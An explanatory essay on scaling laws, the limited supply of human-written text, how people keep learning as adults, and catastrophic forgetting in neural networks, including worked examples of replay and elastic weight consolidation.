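# Learning from ongoing experience as a way past fixed pretraining datasets

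## Fixed datasets, model size and learning from experience

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers. Larger models have many billions of them. The network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about 0.8 of an English word each. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. In this stage, the network goes through a fixed collection of text, mostly from the web, and predicts the next token at each position. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. The loss measures how far the predictions are from the actual text. Researchers measure it on text that was not used in training, and a lower loss generally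 goes with better results on other tasks.

Shorter stages of training follow, which teach the model to hold a conversation or use software tools. The developer normally freezes the weights when it releases the model, because many users share the same network, the developer's tests apply only to the version it tested, and further training on what users type can damage abilities the model already had. A frozen model can still adapt to material in its input, such as a document or an earlier correction, which researchers call in-context learning. This adaptation is lost once the material is no longer in the input, so the developer has to train the model again to make a lasting change.

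People keep learning as adults from what they do and what happens as a result. In 2025 the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that AI agents should learn mainly this way, from data they generate by acting. The idea is appealing partly because human text is finite, and the amount of text available affects how large a model is worth training.

### How the Chinchilla rule splits a training budget

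Developers measure the cost of training in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications of numbers. In a standard dense network, where every parameter takes part in processing every token, the cost is roughly

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

so a laboratory with a set budget can buy a larger model or more training text, and each comes at the expense of the other. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase into size: ten times the compute should buy 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Developers went along with this, and for a while most of the largest models trained on about 300 billion tokens.

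Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. In one of their three methods, they held compute fixed and varied the size of the model. Small models lacked the capacity to represent the patterns in the text, and very large ones used up the compute after too few tokens, so the loss was lowest at a size in between. They repeated this for nine compute budgets and found that the best size and the best number of tokens both grew roughly as the square root of compute, so doubling the model's size calls for doubling the number of tokens. They attributed the disagreement with Kaplan's group partly to that group's use of a single schedule for the size of the training steps in runs of every length.

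To check the prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an older model, had used the same compute to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb. The evidence for this ratio at large scale is thin, because Hoffmann and colleagues had only those two comparable runs, as they acknowledged.

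They also fitted a formula to the loss L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain the three terms in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. E is the loss due to the unpredictability of language itself, which no amount of training removes. The term with N is the loss added by a model that is too small, and the term with D is the loss added by too little text. The Chinchilla rule divides a given amount of compute between model size and text so that the sum is as small as possible. This does not rule out training a larger model on the same text.

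Other groups have since reproduced the finding that size and data should grow together. The exact ratio is less settled: the researchers behind *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cite evidence that fewer tokens per parameter are best when the text is of higher quality. Practice, meanwhile, has moved well away from 20. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, list these ratios:

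| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | about 1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA-1 7B | 7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 143 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 7 billion | 2.0 trillion | 286 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |

Developers deliberately "overtrained" the small recent models in the table far beyond the Chinchilla standard. A developer pays to train a model once but pays to run it for every request, so it can make sense to use extra compute and text to train a smaller model that is cheap to run.

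### How much text there is

The best-known estimate of the supply comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This "effective" stock excludes text too poor to train on and includes the benefit of training on the same text more than once.

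In the full paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, revised 2024) build the estimate up from web pages. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Their simulation accounts for the uncertainty in each number and gives a median of 510 trillion raw tokens, compared with a little under 440 trillion from multiplying the three central values. They then judge that developers could use between 10% and 40% of the deduplicated text without much loss in performance, and scale up this usable amount to account for training on the same text more than once. The whole web, including closed platforms and private messages, might hold 3,100 trillion tokens, but much of that is legally out of reach, and rival companies control different parts of it.

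Training datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and the largest that Villalobos and colleagues knew of in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens. The stock of text grows by less than 10% a year. In their median projection, dataset size catches up with the stock in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Their 2022 analysis had put the date at 2024, based on an estimate of only 10 trillion high-quality tokens. The estimate of usable text rose thirtyfold in two years because later research showed that well-filtered web pages could outperform curated collections of books and papers, and that models could benefit from several passes over the same text. A change that large suggests the current estimate is also uncertain.

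At 20 tokens per parameter, a stock of 300 trillion tokens suits a model of about 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take 6 × 15 trillion × 300 trillion, or about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. Hoffmann and colleagues had already projected similar figures of 10 trillion parameters, 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations, though that model would be some 600 times larger than any in their fitting experiments. Villalobos and colleagues arrive at 5 × 10²⁸ operations for 2028, since they expect models to be using around 400 trillion tokens by then. The largest training runs for which they give an estimate, those of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so the 15-trillion-parameter model would need about 540 times as many. Both of those models date from 2023 and training runs have grown since, so the gap to the largest models of 2026 must be smaller.

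### Past the balanced size

A developer with spare compute could go beyond 15 trillion parameters on the same text. With the constants that van Duijn and colleagues list for the Chinchilla formula, limited model size adds about 0.013 to the loss at 15 trillion parameters, and limited text adds about 0.036. Ten times the parameters would cut the first term to 0.006 and leave the second unchanged. These numbers extrapolate a long way and are only illustrative, but Villalobos and colleagues also found diminishing returns in a toy model. With text held at 300 trillion tokens, performance kept improving with model size until the gain was equivalent to about 100 times more compute under balanced scaling, then leveled off.

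Small experiments with deliberately limited text show that models can benefit from being larger than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests, though with diminishing returns. Lovelace and colleagues trained models on 500 million distinct tokens with a fixed compute budget. The Chinchilla formula, which treats every repeated token as a new one, recommended a model of 700 million parameters and ten passes over the data. A model of 2.2 billion parameters with three passes did better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.7 against 20.4. Counting only distinct tokens, the 20-token rule would have allowed just 25 million parameters. Larger models overfit faster on repeated text, meaning that they memorize it instead of learning patterns that carry over, which is why three passes were enough.

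However, the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) draws on earlier work by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in which longer training of smaller models could compete with enlarging the model. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to a choice of method in that work, and their formula also fits Muennighoff's published data better. Still, the gains from size alone are modest. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), which used 200 million tokens and no limit on compute, ten times the parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that the penalty for scarce text grows with the size of the model, whereas the Chinchilla formula makes it the same for every size. If their finding holds at larger scale, the calculation above overstates the bigger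 model's advantage. They also found that extra training on randomly masked copies of the text was worth about 1.3 times as much distinct data, a modest gain.

A model's useful size is best understood as the size beyond which, with the data available, adding parameters would not improve the model enough to justify the expense. This limit depends on the price of compute, the training method and the design of the network. In a "mixture of experts", for example, only a fraction of the parameters process each token, so the total can grow severalfold with little extra computation per token.

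Overtraining, by contrast, makes text run out at a lower level of compute. With a fixed compute budget, raising the number of tokens per parameter fivefold means training a smaller model on √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. At 100 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens suit a model of 3 trillion parameters and about 5 × 10²⁷ operations. At LLaMA-3 8B's ratio, they would suit a model of only 160 billion parameters. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that fivefold overtraining would use up the stock of text by 2027 and hundredfold overtraining by 2025. The hundredfold case is extreme, since developers normally overtrain small models heavily and their largest ones much less.

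### What developers say about their supply

As late as October 2026, 姚 (2026) repeated Epoch's range in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, along with a warning from the International AI Safety Report 2026 that limited high-quality language data could hold back progress. The shortage varies by language. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to Stan (2026) in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, and Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

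Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, claimed that AI training had "exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" and that AI-written data would have to make up the difference, according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*. This looks like an overstatement about quantity, since datasets hold 10 to 15 trillion tokens and the stock of text is 300 trillion, but it may be nearer the truth for the best text. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nature in December 2024 that the company used public data, non-public data from partnerships, synthetic data and material from human trainers. Access to web text was also narrowing. In the most used, highest-quality web sources, the share of tokens that site owners had closed to crawlers rose from under 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024. Pablo Villalobos told Nature that even a tenfold increase in the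 stock would give only about three years of further growth.

### Experience, and the two things it would have to do

Villalobos and colleagues mention another source, learning from interaction with the world, and think it will probably become necessary at some point if models are to go beyond what people already know. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as a system that acts, observes the effects and uses the feedback to adapt how it acts. Experience is the data this produces. It differs from text a model writes for itself because it depends partly on something outside the model, such as whether a program runs or crashes, or whether a customer accepts or cancels a booking. Reinforcement learning is the main method for using such data. The agent makes many attempts at a task, called episodes, and training makes the actions that earned reward more likely. Continual learning means learning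 from an endless sequence of data while retaining what was learned earlier. A system can use either method without the other. For example, developers can apply reinforcement learning for a few weeks and then freeze the weights, and a network can learn continually from a stream of news articles.

Discussions of learning from experience often merge two questions. The first is whether acting can supply enough new information to make larger models worthwhile. The second is whether a single network can keep absorbing new data for years without forgetting old skills or losing its ability to learn. The Chinchilla experiments don't address the second question, because each model trained once on a fixed mixture of text. They are also an uncertain guide to the first, because the figure of 20 tokens per parameter applies to predicting human text, and an agent may learn much less from the record of its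 tenth failed attempt at a task than from ten pages by ten different authors.

The need for more data and the need for continual learning can also arise separately. A company could collect records of a released model's work for a year, add them to the old text and pretrain a larger model from scratch. That would relieve the data shortage without continual learning, but it would require a full training run each time. A model that updated its weights every night on one user's habits would need continual learning, but the data it gathered would hardly justify adding even a billion parameters.

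## What people go on learning as adults

A child's brain reaches about 90% of its adult volume by about age six, and people then go on learning for decades. Advocates of machines that learn from experience often point to this. Psychologists have measured parts of this later learning well, and have found considerable slowing and forgetting as well as growth.

### Vocabulary

The largest measurements of adult learning are of vocabulary. For *How Many Words Do We Know?*, Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016) listed 61,800 English lemmas, or words without their inflections, so "display" and "displayed" count once. Their online test had 221,268 participants. Each session showed 67 random words from the list and 33 invented ones, and participants marked the words they knew. To correct for guessing, the researchers subtracted the percentage of invented words a person marked from the percentage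 of real ones.

The median native speaker of American English knew 42,000 lemmas at age 20 and 48,200 at 60, a gain of about one word every two days. The spread among people of the same age was much wider, from 27,100 to 51,700 at age 20. The figures compare different people at a single time, so they can't fully separate the effect of age from that of generation or schooling. The test counted a word as known if people recognized that it exists, and Brysbaert and colleagues treat their numbers as upper estimates. People can use perhaps half as many words themselves.

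Vocabulary grows much more slowly in adulthood than in childhood. Americans learn about 1.7 word families a day between the ages of 2 and 20 ("nomad", "nomadic" and "nomadism" are one family), but only one every six days between 20 and 60. *Prevalence norms for 40,777 Catalan words* also shows growth slowing with age, with scores rising by 3.8 percentage points between ages 20 and 30, 1.7 between 40 and 50, and 0.6 between 60 and 70.

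Adults' vocabularies may grow slowly mainly because they encounter few new words, rather than because they become worse at learning them. The more text a person has already encountered, the rarer unfamiliar words become, and the growth that Brysbaert and colleagues measured roughly follows the curve this would produce.

### Abilities that peak at different ages

Other abilities peak at different ages. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* compares 11 age groups on the WAIS-5, a standard intelligence test for adults. Verbal comprehension peaked at ages 45 to 54 and held fairly steady into the early seventies, while processing speed fell from the early twenties onward. *Longitudinal Modeling of Age-Dependent Latent Traits* estimates that executive function (planning and switching between tasks) peaks at 22, memory of events at 28 and working memory at 34. The estimate for memory of events is uncertain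 because many people scored near the top of one of the tests.

These ages depend heavily on the test and the sample. *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories* pooled data on 14,389 adults followed over time and found that attention, language and executive function began to decline in the early thirties, and memory only after 50. Individuals varied widely around these averages.

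Practical skill seems to hold up better than speed. Jeremy Koster and colleagues (2020) assembled about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 people in 40 places. According to *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis*, a simulation study that draws on their results, hunting skill peaked in the early thirties and stayed fairly flat through adulthood. Earlier data had put the peak at 35 to 40. Hunting takes strength as well as knowledge, so hunters' knowledge could still be growing as their strength declines, even if their returns hold steady. The records offer little evidence about how the skill begins, because only 7% of the observations come from people under 20 (*Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood*).

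Some kinds of learning get harder in adulthood. People who start a second language as adults usually master its grammar less fully than people who started as children, though they can keep learning new words. Researchers still dispute how much of the gap comes from age itself and how much from adults having less time and practice.

### Taxi drivers and the cost of new knowledge

Trainee taxi drivers in London must learn about 25,000 streets, which usually takes three to four years. In *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, Woollett and Maguire (2011) scanned the brains of 79 men starting this training and 31 male controls. The two groups did not differ in IQ, memory or brain structure. Three to four years later, they rescanned the controls and 59 of the trainees, of whom 39 had qualified and 20 had not.

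Gray matter had increased in the rear part of the hippocampus in the men who qualified, but not in either of the other groups. One influential theory treats the hippocampus as the brain's fast-learning memory. Both sets of trainees had trained for about three years, but those who qualified had studied for an average of 35 hours a week, compared with 17 for those who didn't. Because Woollett and Maguire compared each man with his own earlier scan, brain differences that existed before training can't explain the result. However, the men weren't randomly assigned to qualify, and the researchers allow that those who did may have had a genetic disposition to change in this way. The scans also can't show whether the extra volume consists of new neurons, more connections or supporting cells.

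The new knowledge seems to have weakened other kinds of memory. The men who qualified had started level with the controls at recalling a complicated figure after 30 minutes, but they did worse once they had qualified. In an earlier comparison, *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory*, licensed drivers recalled fewer newly learned word pairs than other people and had less gray matter at the front of the hippocampus. The follow-up study found no shrinkage there over its three to four years.

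People also forget what they stop using. Conway, Cohen and Stanhope (1991), in *On the Very Long-Term Retention of Knowledge Acquired Through Formal Education*, tested 373 former students of a cognitive psychology course. The students' knowledge declined over the first 36 months and then leveled off. People can therefore keep learning throughout life while forgetting a lot, and a machine would not need perfect retention to match them.

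### How much a person stores

In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986) estimated that an adult's memory holds about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. He based some estimates on the measured rates at which people take information into long-term memory and lose it. For others, he calculated how much information people would need to hold to do as well as they do on memory tests.

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, describe a test in which people have to recognize images they saw earlier. Landauer modeled each remembered image as a random string of bits. If the strings were short, a new image would often match an old one by chance, so he could work out the strings' length from people's accuracy. His estimate was 10 to 14 bits per item.

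Landauer's methods agreed on the order of magnitude, but they can only measure what a test brings out. When a critic challenged the figure, Landauer replied that he had estimated how much people remember, not their underlying capacity. Estimates from anatomy are far larger and less certain. Mollica and Piantadosi cite 10¹³ bits from the number of synapses (connections between neurons) in the cortex, and 10²⁰ from the number of nerve impulses in a lifetime. In the essay *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle objects that the brain is highly redundant, so having many synapses does not prove a large memory.

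Mollica and Piantadosi made their own estimate for language alone. They define the information a learner gains as uncertainty before learning minus uncertainty after it:

information gained = H(before) − H(after)

Most of the estimated total comes from word meanings. The researchers treat a meaning as a region in a space of about 300 dimensions. Before learning a word, a person knows only that its meaning lies in a region of radius R, and learning the word shrinks that region to radius r. From distances between 10,000 nouns in a lexical database, they estimated that learning a meaning supplies between 0.5 and 2 bits per dimension, and settled on 1. For a vocabulary of 40,000 words, that gives 40,000 × 300 × 1 = 12 million bits. If R and r are standard deviations, as they state, their formula for the gain, ½ log₂(R/r), is half the standard one. Correcting it would double the estimate but leave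 it within their range.

The sounds of words add 400,000 bits, knowledge of how common each word is adds 80,000, and grammar adds only about 700. The best guess for the total is 12.5 million bits, with bounds of 0.8 million and 41 million. Over 18 years, the best guess works out to nearly 2,000 bits a day.

The estimate leaves out people's knowledge of which word sequences are likely. Pretraining teaches a language model this knowledge, so the estimate is a poor guide to how many parameters a model needs.

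### Synapses, seconds and tokens

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has often compared the number of synapses in the brain with the length of a life. In a Reddit question-and-answer session in November 2014 (KDnuggets, *Geoff Hinton AMA*, 2014), he put the brain at about 10¹⁴ synapses and a life at about 10⁹ seconds, and concluded that people have many more parameters than data (*Geoffrey Hinton AMA*, 2016). That is 100,000 synapses for every second. A life of 80 years is closer to 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, which lowers the figure to 40,000, and estimates of the number of synapses run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵.

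Language models are at the other extreme, with far more training tokens than parameters. To compare people on the same scale, we can count the words they encounter. Brysbaert and colleagues estimate that someone whose only input is conversation has encountered about 700 million words by age 60. Someone who read 300 words a minute for 16 hours every day would have encountered 6.3 billion. The table converts these counts into tokens at 0.8 words per token.

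| Learner | Synapses or parameters | Tokens met | Synapses or parameters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person of 60, conversation only | 100 trillion | 0.9 billion | about 110,000 |
| Person of 60, constant reading | 100 trillion | 7.9 billion | about 13,000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.05 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.0005 |

These ratios depend on what counts as one piece of data. Words are a small part of what a person takes in, and each optic nerve has about a million fibers. If each fiber supplied one value per second, 10⁹ seconds of sight through one eye would provide 10¹⁵ values, or ten per synapse. Much of that signal is repetitive because one moment looks much like the next, so the useful amount lies somewhere between the extremes. Hinton concluded that people must learn a great deal without labels or instruction, because only perception could supply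 100,000 constraints a second.

In a 2022 interview with AIhub, Hinton counted eye fixations instead, about 5 to 10 billion in a lifetime, which gives at least 10,000 synapses per fixation. To test whether a network could learn with so many parameters per example, he said, he trained one with roughly half a billion parameters on the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network worked, and Hinton explained that a network this large very quickly reaches zero errors on its training data. The ratio again depends on the unit, since half a billion parameters is over 8,000 per image but only about ten per pixel, with 784 pixels in each image.

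### What the brain suggests about model size

In a 2020 interview reposted on Slashdot, Hinton called for a massive increase in the scale of neural networks and noted that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was tiny compared with the brain. Even a model with 15 trillion parameters, the size suited to training on all public text, would have only about a seventh as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

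The human case doesn't show that more experience calls for a larger network, though people often read it that way. Between the ages of 20 and 60, someone who learns only from conversation triples the number of words they have met, from about 234 million to 700 million, while their brain gets no bigger overall. The taxi drivers' extra gray matter was confined to one small region. By Landauer's estimate, the brain has about 100,000 synapses for every bit a person remembers, so it would have had ample room from the start. Landauer speculated that this surplus helps people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively.

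The brain is evidence that a network can be worth building far larger than its data seem to justify. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 60 years of conversation would suit a network of only 44 million parameters, and the brain has about two million times as many synapses. The rule assumes that a developer can always get more text, but a brain can't get more seconds of life and makes up for it with synapses. A developer with plenty of compute and no more text is in a similar position, though current training methods gain only modestly from extra size alone.

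People may need less data than models because they don't start from nothing. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford researcher who studies both brains and neural networks, argues in *Can AI Match the Human Brain?* that evolution can't account for the gap. The genome holds only about 700 megabytes, while a model may train on a trillion words, which would take a person 24,000 years to read. But the genome's size is a poor measure of what it contributes, because selection has shaped it over hundreds of millions of years.

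By October 2023 Hinton had come to doubt that the brain learns better than digital networks. In a panel discussion at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, CBMM (2023), he said that digital networks can store far more knowledge in far fewer weights. He also thought people had been unfairly comparing a student who has years of prior learning with an untrained network. A trained language model learns a new task from a few examples almost as efficiently as the student does. If he is right, machines don't need to match the brain's 100 trillion synapses. They also have the advantage that many copies of one model can pool what they learn.

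## 1989 to 2024: networks that forget and networks that stop learning

People forget gradually. In 1959, the psychologists Barnes and Underwood taught volunteers to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then taught them new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers forgot the first pairs little by little as they learned the new ones. Thirty years later, researchers found that a neural network trained in the same way could lose everything it had learned almost at once, which they called catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work on the problem, credits papers by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen (1989) and Roger Ratcliff (1990) with bringing it to light.

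The finding matters for any machine meant to learn from experience, because experience arrives in order. An agent that spends a month on one kind of work and the next month on another gets its data in two blocks, as McCloskey and Cohen's network did.

### Sums learned and lost

McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network to add using backpropagation, the method used to train nearly all modern networks. Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to an error and shifts the weight to reduce that error. They began with the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1 and continued until the network answered every one correctly. Then they trained it only on the 17 sums that include a 2. Within one to five rounds of the new training, correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later the figure was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was zero. They saw the same abrupt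 collapse in a version closer to the 1959 syllable experiment.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, trained networks on items one after another and then tested whether they could recognize them. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. Their ability to tell studied items from unstudied ones did not improve steadily with more learning, and sometimes got worse.

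Backpropagation had been widely used for several years by 1989, so it is odd that nobody had warned how badly new learning could disrupt old knowledge. McCloskey and Cohen's explanation was that researchers knew about the disruption but tended to describe it as mild or easy to avoid.

These first tests were strict, since they counted an item as forgotten unless the network closely reproduced the right answer. Hetherington and Seidenberg used a gentler measure, the time a network took to relearn the lost material. Relearning was often very fast, so some trace of the old knowledge must have survived in the weights. According to French, later work found that forgetting is sometimes more thorough than this.

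### Two tasks and two weights

A model with only two weights can show how forgetting happens. Its output is w1·x1 + w2·x2, where x1 and x2 are the inputs, and both weights start at 0.

In task A the inputs are (1, 1) and the target is 1. The model outputs 0 at first. Because the inputs are equal, training raises both weights equally until they reach (0.5, 0.5) and the output is 1.

In task B the inputs are (1, 0) and the target is 0, but the model outputs 0.5. Because the second input is 0, w2 doesn't affect the output and training doesn't change it. Training lowers w1 to 0, so the weights become (0, 0.5). The model now solves task B, but its output on task A has fallen to 0.5, half the target.

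Training on the two tasks together finds weights that solve both. Task B requires w1 to be 0, and task A then requires w2 to be 1, so the solution is (0, 1). The model had enough capacity for both tasks, but it lost A because training on B did not include the error on A.

Alternating between the tasks also works, given enough rounds. Training on A again from (0, 0.5) raises each weight by 0.25, and training on B again returns w1 to 0, leaving weights of (0, 0.75) and an output of 0.75 on A. Each further round of A and then B halves the remaining error on A.

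In pretraining, developers shuffle the text, so a single batch might mix Python code, Turkish news and recipes, and every update is a compromise among them. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, explain that forgetting doesn't occur when tasks are mixed like this, because training can fit the weights to all of them jointly.

The problem returns when new data arrives after training has ended. According to *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), developers have usually responded by abandoning the trained network and starting over with a fresh one, which learns from all the data collected so far.

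### A fast store and a slow store

Brains can't shuffle a lifetime of experience before learning from it, yet they don't usually forget catastrophically. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed that this is because the brain has two memory systems that learn at different speeds. One consists of the hippocampus, whose rear part grew in trainees who qualified as London taxi drivers, and some neighboring structures. The other is the neocortex, the large outer part of the brain that handles perception, language and most skilled behavior.

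Much of their evidence comes from people with brain damage. In the 1950s, surgeons removed large parts of the hippocampal system on both sides of the brain of a patient known as HM. Afterward he had profound difficulty remembering new events, and he had lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation. His intellect and his memories of the distant past seemed intact. In some other severe cases, the memory loss extends back 15 years or more. Patients like HM can still acquire skills through practice, such as tracing a figure seen only in a mirror.

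Experiments on rats gave a clearer result. When researchers damaged the hippocampal system within 24 hours of an experience, the rats later behaved as if it had never happened. When they waited longer, the rats remembered much better. If the memory merely faded with time, waiting longer would have made it worse, so something must move or change form over that time.

The theory describes this process in steps:

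1. An experience sets off a pattern of activity spread widely across the neocortex.
2. The hippocampus stores a compressed version of the pattern quickly, using only a small fraction of its neurons. Two similar events therefore share few neurons, and storing one does little harm to the other.
3. Later, during recall or while the animal rests or sleeps, the hippocampus reactivates the original pattern in the neocortex.
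4. Each reactivation changes the connections in the neocortex a little. After enough of them, the neocortex can produce the memory without help.

The neocortex has to learn slowly to find what many experiences have in common. McClelland and colleagues took this point from artificial networks, which discover such structure only if each example changes the weights slightly and examples of different kinds alternate. In the two-weight model, the hippocampus would store a copy of task A and keep presenting it while the neocortex learned task B.

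Animals may not be protected from catastrophic forgetting in every kind of learning. French describes experiments in which rats learned to expect food 40 seconds after a signal, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. The second switch took as long as the first, as though nothing remained of the original training. Rats that had learned both intervals during the same period could later switch between them quickly. French interprets the first result as possible catastrophic forgetting, and the second as what we would expect from shuffled training.

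### Replaying old data

Most engineering remedies for forgetting fall into three families. In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) call these rehearsal, which replays old data; regularization, which penalizes changes to important weights; and architecture-based methods, which add and separate parameters.

Replay is the method closest to what the hippocampus is thought to do. The developer keeps a sample of the old data, or trains a second model to generate imitations of it, and mixes some of this into each batch of new data. Every update then takes error on the old tasks into account, so the result approaches that of training on all the data together.

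In the two-weight model, training with any steady share of task A examples would eventually reach (0, 1), because those weights satisfy both tasks perfectly, though a smaller share would take longer. In a real network, no setting of the weights is perfect for everything, so the share also determines how well the final weights perform on old tasks relative to new ones.

Chen and colleagues regard replay as the most direct protection against forgetting, but it requires the developer to store old training data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected that the amount of stored data would have to grow in proportion to the number of tasks. This objection is weak for text, since the 15 trillion tokens used to train LLaMA-3 8B would fill only about 60 terabytes at four bytes a token. Training on them again would cost more than storing them. Privacy can be a harder obstacle, because a company may have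 no right to keep the records it would need to replay.

### Penalties on changing important weights

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, wanted a method that needed no old data. They took inspiration from studies of mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses strengthen and stay that way for months while it learns other things, and selectively erasing those changes makes the mouse lose the skill. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), makes the weights that mattered for an old task harder to change.

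After training on task A, the developer records the value of each weight, θ*(A,i), and calculates a score F(i) for how much the task depends on it. The score is an entry from the Fisher information matrix, a statistical measure of how sharply the network's predictions respond to a small change in a weight. Near the end of training it approximates the curvature of the loss, and the developer can compute it from the same gradients that training already uses. Training on task B then minimizes

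L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · F(i) · (θ(i) − θ*(A,i))²

where L_B is the loss on task B alone, the sum runs over all the weights, and λ sets how much the old task counts against the new one. The added term acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the springs are stiffest on the weights that task A depends on most.

The formula has a justification in probability theory. After task A, some settings of the weights are more plausible than others, and these plausibilities can serve as the starting point for task B. Nobody can calculate the plausibility of every setting for a large network, so EWC approximates them with a bell curve centered on the weights found for task A.

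Applied at strength λ = 1, the penalty doesn't rescue the two-weight model. Suppose the loss is half the squared error. Either weight changes task A's output by exactly as much as the weight itself changes, so both importance scores are 1. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), training on task B minimizes

½·w1² + ½·(w1 − 0.5)² + ½·(w2 − 0.5)²

The second weight stays at 0.5, and the first settles at 0.25, halfway between its old value of 0.5 and the 0 that task B requires. Task A now gives 0.75 and task B gives 0.25, so neither is solved. Changing the strength λ wouldn't help, because it only shifts error from one task to the other, and the two errors always add up to 0.5.

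The penalty fails here because it treats each weight separately. Task A requires only that the two weights add up to 1, so lowering w1 and raising w2 by the same amount would not hurt performance on it. The full Fisher matrix, which has an entry for every pair of weights, captures this relationship, and a penalty based on it would lead to (0, 1). But for a network the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, the full matrix would have about 5 × 10²¹ entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, which has one entry for each weight.

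Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected large networks to avoid this kind of problem, since they have many more weights than a task needs and many settings of those weights perform equally well. For example, if we add a third weight whose input is 0 in task A and 1 in task B, task A doesn't depend on it, so EWC gives it an importance of 0 and lets it change freely. EWC then leaves the first two weights at 0.5 and sets the third to −0.5, which solves both tasks exactly. Plain training would split the correction between the first and third weights, and task A's output would drop to 0.75. Spare parameters can therefore help a network retain old skills, which is a reason to use a larger model apart from the amount of data it has to learn.

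Small-scale experiments supported the idea behind elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Each task used the MNIST handwritten digits with their pixels scrambled in a different fixed way. Plain training on the tasks in sequence caused severe forgetting. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in error rates, whereas earlier methods had handled two at most.

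The researchers also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, with long stretches on one game before a switch to another. Each game's score was capped at human level, which counted as 1, so the highest possible total was 10. An agent with ordinary training never learned to play more than one game at a time, and its total stayed below 1, while agents with EWC learned to play several. However, the agents with EWC also had a module for recognizing which game was being played, a small number of weights specific to each game, and a separate short-term replay store for each game.

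Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a study also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and added a version with rotated images. They confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting, but found that it makes learning new tasks slightly less efficient. This loss of efficiency could grow as a network learns more tasks, because each finished task adds to the penalty for changing weights and nothing in the formula reduces it. A network of fixed size will therefore have fewer and fewer weights that are free to change.

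### Adding or separating parameters

The remaining remedies give each task its own parameters. The developer freezes the existing weights, adds a small set of new ones, and trains only those on the new task. In use, the network combines the frozen weights with the set for the current task. It keeps its old abilities as long as the system picks the right set, because the weights behind them haven't changed. Some methods avoid adding parameters by finding a different subnetwork for each task within one fixed network.

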